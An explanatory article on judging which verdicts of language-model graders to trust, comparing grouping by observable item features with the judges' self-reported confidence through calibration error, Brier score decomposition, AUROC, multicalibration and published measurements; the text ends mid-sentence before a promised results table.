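# Grouping Model Judgements by Observable Features or by Self-Reported Confidence

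## Two ways to tell which model judgements to trust

Language models now do much of the marking in artificial intelligence research. They grade answers to test questions, pick the better of two chatbot replies, and label data that people used to label by hand. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A model judge is a language model used this way, and an item is what it judges, which consists of the question, the answer or answers, and any rubric (the written marking criteria). *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a review of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

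Suppose a lecturer uses a model to mark short science answers, and it gets about 80% of them right. That accuracy is realistic. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judged whether students' answers met a rubric item, and it matched the reference label on 79.1% of 10,804 short science answers. With about one mark in five wrong, the lecturer shouldn't return the marks unchecked, but re-marking every answer would remove the reason for using the model. The lecturer therefore has to decide which of the model's marks to accept.

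Knowing which judgements to trust is only possible if errors are more common in some groups of judgements than in others, and often they are. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave seven model judges 900 answers to open-domain questions and asked whether each answer contained a factual error. The three best judges were right on 86–88% of the answers. They disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20–23% of answers that were cut off at the length limit. Length may not be the cause, because most of the cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where the human annotators also agreed with each other least. Length can still help sort verdicts even if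 it isn't the cause, as long as new items resemble the labelled ones.

Judgements can be grouped by an observable input feature, which is a property of the item that anyone can compute without asking the judge. Examples are answer length, topic and the presence of a rationale. Each group is a stratum, and the user measures the judge's accuracy in each stratum on items that already have labels. Labels are the main expense. With 100 labelled items in a stratum where the judge is right 80% of the time, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 72% and 88%. Each added feature multiplies the number of strata, so three features with four levels each make 64 strata and require 6,400 labels at 100 per stratum.

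The alternative is to ask the judge how confident it is in each judgement and group the judgements by its answer. This takes one extra question or one extra field in the output. Valjakka and colleagues asked for a verdict and a number between 0 and 1 in the same prompt. Labels are still necessary, because nobody knows in advance whether judgements with a stated confidence of 90% are correct about 90% of the time. But one labelled sample from the whole pool can serve for a first check, and the stated confidence can differ between two items with the same observable features.

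### Item, trace and reported number

People often confuse three kinds of signal. An item feature is a property of the item that its writer fixed before the judge saw it. A trace feature is an observable property of the text a model writes while reaching its verdict or answer, such as its length or the number of hedging words. Self-reported confidence, also called elicited or verbalized confidence, is the probability or rating of being right that the model states when asked.

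"Length" is the most confusing term because it can mean the length of the answer being judged or of the judge's own reasoning. Replacing the judge changes the reasoning but not the answer, so a rule based on answer length keeps the same strata, although their accuracies need to be measured again.

Much of the evidence on traces concerns models that answer questions, not models that judge. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that output length separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on one benchmark. *U-Space* (2026) found that the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped so heavily that length was useful in aggregate but not enough to judge a single example. *U-Space* also tested keeping the question and answer fixed while filling the reasoning with irrelevant counting, and the uncertainty estimate was still sensitive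 to length.

Two more signals stand close to reported confidence. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict token, which a program reads from the model's output distribution. Agreement across repeated samples, or self-consistency, is the share of votes that the most common verdict receives when the same judge answers several times with some randomness. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues computed all three for yes-or-no grading:

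- For reported confidence, the judge gave a rating from 1 to 10, and the researchers subtracted 1 and divided by 9. A rating of 8 thus becomes 0.78.
- For token probability, they added up the probability of every spelling of the chosen verdict among the 20 likeliest tokens.
- For agreement, they ran the judge five times. Three votes to two gives 0.6, and a unanimous vote gives 1.

Agreement therefore required five calls to the model, while the others required one. It also misses any error that the judge makes every time. In that study, 89.5% of the votes were unanimous, but the majority verdicts were wrong on more than a fifth of the answers in every dataset, so at least half of the errors must have had unanimous votes. Althoubi offers a partial explanation from question answering. In all ten comparisons, switching on a reasoning mode with the same model weights made two wrong answers to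 a problem more likely to match.

Token probabilities are not always available. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 supply them only in some configurations. Their meaning can also change. In one of the models Althoubi tested, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

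One signal also cannot stand in for another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and a token probability on the same 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31 against 0.21 and 0.19, but with so few questions the differences are well within the margin of error.

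According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models report higher confidence on answers they get right, though the relationship is imperfect. Work from 2023 and 2024 found that stated confidence was usually too high but sometimes more reliable than token probabilities, and the common advice for judges became to prefer token probabilities. Newer results have revised this advice. Hsiao found that on subjective criteria, stated confidence held up better than a score built from token probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

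### The measures, on ten judgements

The standard measures are easiest to follow in a small example. These ten judgements are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Judgement | Answer judged | Reported confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 90% | right |
| 2 | short | 90% | right |
| 3 | short | 90% | right |
| 4 | short | 90% | right |
| 5 | short | 60% | right |
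| 6 | long | 90% | right |
| 7 | long | 90% | right |
| 8 | long | 90% | wrong |
| 9 | long | 60% | right |
| 10 | long | 60% | wrong |

**Reliability** is the rate at which verdicts match the reference labels. Here it is 80% overall, 100% for short answers and 60% for long ones. Five labels per group are weak evidence, because a judge with a true reliability of 60% would match all five about 8% of the time. Psychometricians use the same word for a different quantity, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against reading their coefficients as a judge's ability, because the coefficients depend partly on which samples the judge scored.

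**Calibration** is agreement between stated probability and observed accuracy among the judgements given that probability. Of the seven verdicts at 90%, six are right, which is 86%. Of the three at 60%, two are right, or 67%. So the judge is a little overconfident at the top and a little underconfident at the bottom. (Multicalibration requires such a match within every one of a chosen collection of possibly overlapping groups.)

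**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, sorts judgements into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. With one bin for each stated value:

ECE = 0.7 × |0.857 − 0.9| + 0.3 × |0.667 − 0.6| = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05

ECE depends on how the analyst chooses the bins. If all ten judgements go into a single bin, the average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 80%, so the ECE falls to 0.01 even though the judge hasn't changed. ECE also depends on the difficulty of the items, because a judge that always claims near-certainty looks well calibrated when nearly every verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small fine-tuned judge had an ECE of 0.263 on a hard benchmark and 0.007 on an easier one.

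The **Brier score** is calculated without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Each right verdict at 90% adds 0.01, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right verdict adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten verdicts is 1.55, so the Brier score is 0.155.

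**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks right judgements above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Eight right and two wrong judgements make 16 pairs. Of the two wrong ones, judgement 10 ranks below six right ones and ties with two, for 7 points, while judgement 8 only ties with six, for 3 points. The AUROC is therefore 10 out of 16, or 0.625. The larger models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested did about as well, averaging between 0.61 and 0.64 with reported confidence.

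Suppose the judge had given the same ten verdicts but reported 80% confidence in each. Or suppose the user ignored the judge's reported confidence and assigned each verdict the measured reliability of its stratum, 100% for short answers and 60% for long ones.

| Score attached to each verdict | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as reported | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.625 |
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
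| Reliability of the stratum | 0 | 0.120 | 0.81 |

The judge that always says 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a lecturer with time to re-mark three answers no reason to pick any three over the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a constant forecast of 70%. Changing the bins does not fix this. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under the calibration measures known before it, always predicting the overall rate scores at least as well as honest and informative forecasts. The Brier score penalises the constant judge here by only 0.005, so AUROC is the figure to use when the task is picking verdicts for review.

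The last row of the table uses the same ten labels to set the scores and to test them. This makes any grouping look better than it is, so a fair test would need new items. The row does show that a stratum's reliability is a kind of confidence that the user assigns, so the same measures apply to both ways of grouping.

### When the label is an opinion

Everything above treats the reference label as the truth. Often the label is one person's verdict or the majority verdict of several people, so an "error" may be a disagreement. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on 77.6% of the responses they marked, while the model judge agreed with the annotators' majority on 82.9%. The sample is tiny (35 responses for the second figure), but it would be odd to count the remaining 17% simply as the judge's mistakes.

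Some disagreement arises because raters have to pick a single answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider raters who think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable for an item but must choose one. The resulting label doesn't show the rater's doubt. In the paper's study of toxicity ratings, the judge selected using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one selected when the researchers accounted for the fact that more than one answer can be reasonable.

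The criterion in the prompt matters even more. Human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues marked an answer as wrong only if it contained a contradiction or a false specific claim. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to flag anything that the short reference answer did not support, its verdicts differed from the human labels on 385 of the 900 answers. When the prompt used the annotators' criterion instead, they differed on 123. In most of the 385 disagreements, the model had correctly applied a different criterion.

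Labels can also come from the judges under test. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran 60 judge designs on 600 answers and took the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. They labelled the other 47 items, which they call ambiguous, by hand. Average accuracy was 96.5%, mostly because of this labelling method. The majority verdict counted as the truth on 553 answers, so the average would have been about 90% even if every verdict on the ambiguous items had been wrong. Ambiguity in this sense is also not a feature of the item itself, because identifying it takes 60 verdicts.

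The answer-length result partly holds up under this scrutiny. Valjakka and colleagues compared agreement on complete and broken-off answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For broken-off answers, kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.75 between the two human annotators, and from 0.79 to 0.56 between GPT-5.4 and the main annotator. People also agreed less on broken-off answers, but the drop was more than twice as large when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

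## What the theory of calibration says about each way of grouping

A calibration check pools all verdicts with the same stated confidence, whatever the items were, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) give an example in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*. A model answers four questions with 80% confidence, and its answers have a 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% chance of being right. The average is 80%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if the first two questions belong to one topic and the last two to another, the model is right 65% of the time on the first topic and 95% on the second. A user who asks only about the first topic and relies on the stated confidence will trust the model too much.

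Errors in a model's confidence can cancel out across different kinds of question. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, expect this from a model that names the capitals of US states and also cites papers for theorems in functional analysis. Its confidence could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, and still be perfectly calibrated overall. Such cancelling also occurs in real data. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at computer-security answers with about 76% confidence. They found that 50.0% were right where the model's reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the other answers.

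Feature strata have a matching weakness, because they can hide differences in accuracy within a stratum. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender could give every member of a community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. This score is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who are likely to repay. Similarly, if a judge is right on 85% of short answers, every short answer gets a score of 85%, even though the judge may almost always be right on some and right only about half the time on others. More labels make the 85% more precise, but they reveal this difference only if the user splits the stratum.

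### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score can be split into parts that keep these problems separate. Let S be the score for a verdict, A(S) the accuracy among all verdicts with that score, and p the judge's overall accuracy. Then:

Brier score = mean of (S − A(S))² − variance of A(S) + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, the squared gap between score and accuracy. The second is the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between score levels. It has a minus sign because more resolution is better. The third is the uncertainty, which depends only on how often the judge is right, so no way of scoring a fixed set of verdicts can change it.

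The formula takes two steps to derive. Detommaso and colleagues show that the Brier score equals the calibration error plus the average variance of the outcome among verdicts with the same score. The total variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is p(1 − p), which equals the average variance within score levels plus the variance between them. The average variance within levels is therefore p(1 − p) minus the variance between levels.

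Here is the split for the ten invented judgements from the previous section:

| Score for each verdict | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as reported | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| 80% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Reliability of the stratum | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.120 |

Text length did better than reported confidence in that example almost entirely because of resolution. If the user recalibrates the confidence by replacing 90% with the observed 86% and 60% with the observed 67%, the calibration error falls to zero, but the Brier score only improves from 0.155 to 0.152.

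Stated confidence can have both calibration error and resolution. A user with labels can remove the calibration error, but the resolution doesn't change, because changing the number attached to a confidence level doesn't separate the verdicts inside it. Feature strata have no calibration error if the user knows their true accuracies, since each stratum's score is its accuracy. Their resolution is the variance in accuracy between strata, which the user can increase only by finding features that better separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

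*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the Brier score in a related way, into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. The grouping loss measures what the resolution misses, which is the variance of the true probabilities among items that share a score. For example, if a classifier gives a set of patients a 60% probability of cancer and 60% of them have it, half of the set could still have a true probability of 100% and the other half 20%. "Irreducible" has a stricter meaning here than in the formula above, because it covers only the randomness that would remain if each item's true probability were known.

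Nobody observes those true probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that dividing the items into strata by any features gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. If items with the same score have different accuracies in different strata, the variance between those accuracies is part of the loss. The rest comes from differences within strata, which the bound leaves out. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this method to language models, comparing error rates across subgroups that share a confidence score. According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), Murphy and Winkler already noted in 1977 that a forecast can have no calibration loss within its groups and still have a grouping loss.

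Wide confidence bins can make a feature look more useful than it is. Suppose a bin runs from 80% to 100%, and within it the judge mostly states 95% for short texts and 85% for long ones. Splitting the bin by length will show a difference in accuracy, but the judge's stated confidence already reflected that difference. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning can only inflate the grouping loss, and they subtract the inflation from their estimate.

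### Four cells

Suppose a judge's verdicts fall equally into four cells, with these accuracies:

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Long text | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Both | 85% | 65% | 75% |

When the score for a group equals its true accuracy p, the group's Brier score is p(1 − p). Giving every verdict the overall rate of 75% gives a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Grouping by length gives 0.85 × 0.15 for short texts and 0.65 × 0.35 for long ones, an average of 0.1775. Grouping by confidence gives the same average. Grouping by both gives an average over the four cells of (0.0475 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0.2475) / 4 = 0.1675.

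Each split improves the Brier score by 0.01, which is the square of the 10 points by which it moves each group's score. This gain is small relative to the whole Brier score, most of which comes from the randomness of single outcomes. It matters more to a lecturer who can accept only a quarter of the marks unchecked. If the lecturer chooses them from the short texts alone, or from the high-confidence verdicts alone, 15% of the accepted marks are wrong. If the lecturer chooses short texts with high-confidence verdicts, 5% are wrong.

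The example also shows both kinds of hidden error. If the judge states 85% for high confidence and 65% for low, it is perfectly calibrated, yet both numbers are 10 points too low for short texts and 10 points too high for long ones. The estimates for the length strata are also accurate on average, but each stratum combines high- and low-confidence verdicts, whose accuracies differ by 20 points.

How much a second variable adds depends on how closely it follows the first. Suppose the four accuracies stay the same, but 80% of short texts get high confidence and 80% of long texts get low confidence. Grouping by either variable alone now lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1619, because each carries much of the other's information. Adding the second variable lowers it only to 0.1555. If confidence followed length perfectly, the second variable would add nothing.

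### What the extra cells cost

These figures assume that the user knows the true accuracies. In practice the user estimates them from labels, and the estimation error adds to the Brier score. With n labels spread equally over K cells, each cell has n/K labels, so the estimate for a cell has variance p(1 − p) × K/n. Averaged over the cells, the cost is:

cost = K × (mean of p(1 − p)) / n

The table gives the expected Brier score for the original example, with the four cells equally common.

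| Grouping | Rates known | 100 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one cell) | 0.1875 | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Length or confidence (two cells) | 0.1775 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| Both (four cells) | 0.1675 | 0.174 | 0.201 |

With 100 labels, the four cells are clearly best. With 20 labels they are worst, since each rate rests on five verdicts, and the user would do better to ignore both variables than to combine them this way. The break-even points are low here because both variables are strong. Two cells are best from 17 to 31 labels, and four are best from 32 upwards. (Equal spreading is also not the most efficient way to use labels.)

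Further splits quickly become harder to justify. For example, a stratum might contain a tenth of all verdicts, with the judge right on 78% of those in the stratum. With 100 labels in total, spread in proportion to the size of the strata, splitting this stratum in half is worthwhile only if the accuracies of the halves differ by at least about 24 points. With 1,000 labels, a difference of about 8 points is enough.

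Estimating every cell separately also wastes labels when the cells have something in common. In the example, short texts are 20 points more accurate than long ones at both confidence levels. A regression can therefore estimate three numbers instead of four: a baseline, an effect for length and an effect for confidence. With 20 labels, its expected Brier score is about 0.193, better than any row in the table. The regression works here because length and confidence don't interact. If the judge's confidence were informative only on short texts, the regression would get the cells wrong no matter how many labels it had.

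Manggala and colleagues use a compromise called partial pooling. Their model estimates a general relation between stated confidence and accuracy, then lets the baseline and slope vary by stratum. The fewer labels a stratum has, the more its estimate is pulled toward the general relation. They tested this on the confidence that two language models, Mistral and Gemma, stated when answering questions rather than judging. They formed the strata by grouping questions and answers with similar text, and used another model, Llama 3.1, to label the answers right or wrong.

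On MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within strata was 0.53–0.64 for raw confidence. Recalibrating without the strata reduced the gap to 0.20–0.39, estimating each stratum separately reduced it to 0.17–0.23, and partial pooling reduced it to 0.15–0.18. A version that fitted one relation for all strata before the final binning did almost as well as partial pooling, at 0.16–0.18, so letting the relation vary across strata added little on this test.

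Guarantees require many more labels than averages do. Manggala and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every combination of stratum and confidence bin at once, whatever the distribution of the data. To keep every error within 10 percentage points, they recommend about 300 labels per bin with 1,000 labels in total, and about 500 per bin with 20,000. The user with 1,000 labels can therefore have only three bins. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors will be smaller, but it allows only weak guarantees about each individual cell.

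### Multicalibration

Crossing all the features with confidence soon produces too many cells to label. Ten yes-or-no features and five confidence levels make 5,120 cells. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, a weaker requirement that still protects against hidden errors. The user chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the score must be calibrated within each. An item can belong to "short answers", "chemistry" and "no rationale" at once, and the score must be calibrated in all three groups, but not necessarily in their intersection.

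"Multicalibration: Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" develops the idea of calibration within many groups to make decisions about people, such as lending, fairer. Calibration in every possible subset would require perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. The paper therefore considers only groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

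Detommaso and colleagues brought multicalibration to language-model confidence, and they measure it as follows. For a group g and a score value v, let the gap Δ(v, g) be the accuracy of the items in g with score v, minus v. A score S is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups G if:

P(g) × E[Δ(S, g)² | item in g] ≤ α for every g in G

Here P(g) is the share of all items that belong to g, and E is the average over the items in g. Multiplying by P(g) allows larger errors in rarer groups, where there is less data to detect them. If G has a single group containing every item, the definition reduces to ordinary calibration.

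The basic algorithm, iterative grouped histogram binning, repeatedly corrects the largest error:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.001.
2. For each combination of a group and a score value, multiply the share of items in it by the squared gap.
3. Take the combination with the largest product and replace the score of its items with their observed accuracy, rounded to the grid. Leave all other scores alone.
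4. Compute the products again and repeat, stopping once every group meets the tolerance α.

The corrections have to be repeated because groups overlap. Raising the scores of short answers also changes the scores of some chemistry answers, which may then need correcting. The process ends because each correction lowers the Brier score by the product from step 2, apart from rounding. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds.

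In the four-cell example, suppose the judge states 85% and 65%, and the groups are short and long texts. Each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the items and has a gap of 10 points, so its share of the items times its squared gap is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The algorithm can start with any of them. Changing the score for short texts from 85% to 95% lowers the Brier score from 0.1775 to 0.1750, and three more corrections lower it to 0.1675. With α = 0.001, the algorithm needs only these four rounds, although the theoretical limit is four million.

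The tolerance has to be small because it applies to squared errors. In the example, each group starts with P(g) × E[Δ²] = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so a tolerance of 0.01 would stop the algorithm before its first correction and leave every score wrong by 10 points.

Both ways of grouping are special cases of this procedure. If the judge states the same confidence every time and the groups are separate strata, the algorithm gives each stratum its measured reliability. If there is only one group, the algorithm recalibrates the stated confidence. If the confidence score is informative and there are several feature groups, it keeps the judge's distinctions between similar-looking items and corrects them where they are wrong for a particular kind of item. A user with enough labels can therefore use both features and confidence.

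*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tests this on a model judge. A 30-billion-parameter model compared pairs of answers from five datasets and stated its confidence that people would prefer the first one. The study grouped the comparisons by the position of the answers, their relative length, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. Given only the stated confidence and a numerical summary of the texts, the calibration procedure reduced the largest calibration error in any group by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family, compared with the judge's raw confidence. Telling the procedure which groups each comparison belonged to lowered the errors further, by an average of 32% for length.

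Some of this improvement could come from having labels, which some of the main competing methods did not use. But the procedure also had lower error than ordinary recalibration with the same kind of labelled data in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Calibration can change accuracy here because the score is a preference between two answers, so a correction that moves it across 50% reverses the verdict.

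### Groups, small cells and new data

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. If length matters but the collection omits it, a multicalibrated score can still be too high for every long text. The theory in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* offers partial protection for groups that nobody named, as long as the calibration procedure can recover the pattern of their errors from its summary of the text. If the summary loses that pattern, the bias can remain in full unless someone names the group.

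Adding groups usually helps, but Fedorova and colleagues construct a case with three kinds of item in which an extra group makes the final Brier score worse. The algorithm corrects the largest error first, which moves two kinds of item to the same score as the third. On average that score is close enough to the truth for the algorithm to stop, so it never separates the three kinds again. The example uses a very loose tolerance of 0.2, and with a stricter one the algorithm would have continued.

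Small cells cause more trouble in practice. Detommaso and colleagues tested the basic algorithm with four language models on six question-answering datasets. Their starting score was the probability the model gave to the token "True" when asked whether an answer was correct, not a confidence the model stated. On all six datasets, the basic algorithm had a worse Brier score on new items than ordinary recalibration, which ignores the groups, because it had fitted corrections to cells with too few labels.

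The improved algorithm differs from the original in three ways. It corrects all of a group's items that score above or below a threshold, rather than only those with one exact score, which makes the cells larger. It adjusts scores along a fitted curve instead of setting them all to one value. It also stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves, or when the next cell is too small. Most of the gain came from the larger cells.

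The improved version beat ordinary recalibration on five of the six datasets, but never by more than about 0.005. Ordinary recalibration had already improved the raw scores by between 0.025 and 0.27. So most of the benefit in this study came from correcting the score as a whole. The gain from groups depends on how much they add to what the score already shows about errors, as in the four-cell example with correlated variables.

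In the worst case, multicalibration also needs more labels as the user demands more precision. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that keeping the expected calibration error below ε in every group takes about 1/ε³ labels, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes roughly eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration, which needs about 1/ε². Ordinary calibration needs fewer labels partly because always predicting the overall rate satisfies it. Multicalibration also needs only about 1/ε² labels when the number of groups is fixed, because the user can estimate the accuracy of every combination of groups separately. But the number of combinations can double with each added group, so this is practical only for a short list of groups.

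Finally, the labelled items have to resemble the new ones, although including a feature in the grouping protects against a change in how common that feature is. If the next batch in the four-cell example consists entirely of long texts, calibration on confidence alone will overstate accuracy by 10 points at both confidence levels, while scores for the four separate cells will still be right. Including the feature doesn't help if the accuracies inside the cells change, for example because the new questions are harder or the rubric is different.

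That kind of change can make calibrated confidence scores worse than uncalibrated ones. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic on MMLU, where the model answered 83% of questions correctly, and applied the result to PopQA, a set of factual questions where it answered only 21% correctly. The Brier score on PopQA rose from 0.382 without calibration to 0.468 with it. Calibrating on labelled PopQA questions instead lowered it to 0.114.

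## Measurements of how well judges report their own confidence

All of these methods need a confidence score that carries some information about the judge's errors. In a March 2026 study of automated grading, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured how much information judges' own confidence ratings carry. Seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters graded 8,392 responses to four chemistry questions (RiceChem), the 10,804 short science answers from the lecturer's example (SciEntsBank), and 3,559 answers about electric circuits, averaging about ten words each (Beetle).

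| Signal | ECE, three smaller models | ECE, four larger models | ECE, all | Brier score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.166 | 0.223 |
| Agreement over five samples | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.235 | 0.244 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE for both model sizes on all three datasets. Agreement did badly mainly because most votes were unanimous, which made its average confidence about 97%, while the majority verdicts were right only about 74% of the time. That 23-point gap accounts for almost all of its ECE.

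GPT-OSS-120B was the best-calibrated judge, with an average ECE of 0.100 for stated confidence. Changing its reasoning effort between low, medium and high moved the ECE by less than 0.01 on each dataset. Reasoning mattered more for Qwen3-80B, which comes in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The reasoning version was better calibrated on the long chemistry answers (an ECE of 0.142 against 0.197) but worse on both sets of short answers.

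The ratings were much worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.57–0.59 for the smaller models and only a little higher for the larger models. On two of the three datasets, the larger models' token probabilities ranked verdicts slightly better than their ratings did. Most scores were also close together, with 86% of the ratings and token probabilities above 0.8, so a lecturer who re-marked only answers with confidence below 0.5 would re-mark almost nothing. If at most 10% of the unchecked marks could be wrong, a lecturer using GPT-OSS-120B on SciEntsBank could accept only about 20% of the marks unchecked. With a 5% limit, the share would be 11.5%.

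The raw ratings generally had worse Brier scores than a constant probability set to the models' overall accuracy. The larger models were right on 78.3% of the SciEntsBank answers on average. Giving every verdict that probability would score about 0.170, from the formula p(1 − p), while the ratings scored a worse 0.183. The constant would also have scored better than the ratings on the other two datasets, and on all three for the smaller models. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings did slightly better than its own constant on RiceChem and SciEntsBank, and slightly worse on Beetle. The comparison gives the constant an advantage, because calculating overall accuracy requires labels. But a user with those labels should recalibrate the ratings before relying on them.

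### The same rating on different items

As the previous section showed, a single recalibration curve can be wrong in opposite directions for different kinds of item. This happens if, for example, a judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% between confidence ratings of 7 and 10 on short answers, but only from 70% to 75% on long ones.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested for such differences with regressions that allowed baseline accuracy to vary by student, answer and rubric item. Each regression included an interaction between confidence and a feature of the text. The interaction's coefficient measures how much the slope linking confidence to accuracy changes when the feature rises by one standard deviation. The table gives the median absolute value of these coefficients.

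| Dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.246 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| SciEntsBank | 0.162 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Beetle | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.076 |

The slope for stated confidence shifted two to five times as much as the slopes for the other signals. A stronger overall relation to accuracy is unlikely to explain this, because the three signals had similar AUROCs. Depending on the dataset, 24% to 44% of the interactions for stated confidence were statistically significant. Stated confidence was the best-calibrated signal on average, but its relation to accuracy varied the most between items. Multicalibration addresses this kind of error, which average calibration can hide.

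A user can't use the regressions to correct the ratings, because the paper gives neither the direction of the effects nor the individual features behind them. It does report that 73.3% of interactions with "response-level" features were significant, compared with 12.4% for features of the question and none for features of the rubric. The researchers took features from both the students' answers and the judges' output, and the paper doesn't specify which of these "response-level" means. If it means the judges' output, the response-level features are trace features, which change with the judge.

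### Overconfidence on hard items

Other studies report much worse results for stated confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models that were current in mid-2025 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. ECE ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B to 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo, with 0.180 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.393 for GPT-4o.

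The highest of these figures may be unreliable. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, but the paper reports 20% for Mistral-Nemo, 27% for GPT-4.1-nano and 42% for Llama-3.3-70B, without explaining why. It gives Llama-3.3-70B an ECE of 0.474. In the December 2025 study by Radharapu and colleagues, a Llama judge of the same size had an ECE of 0.145 and was right on 64% of JudgeBench pairs. Most of the difference in ECE comes from the difference in accuracy. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the judges that were right more than 60% of the time had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.27.

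Their results also partly agree with the grading study about which signal to use. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement across ten samples for nine of the fourteen judges, and a lower ECE than token probability for six of the eight judges with both measures. Stated confidence can still be far too high even when it is better calibrated than the alternatives.

Radharapu and colleagues compared stated confidence with a method that bypasses what the judge writes. A linear probe is a small regression that predicts whether a verdict is right from the judge's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes internally. The researchers trained a probe for each of eight judges on 4,000 labelled comparisons from a dataset called PPE. One part of PPE asks which answer people preferred, and the other asks which answer is correct. They also tested the probes on JudgeBench and on RewardBench,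 a generally easier set of comparisons. Averaged over the eight judges, the results were:

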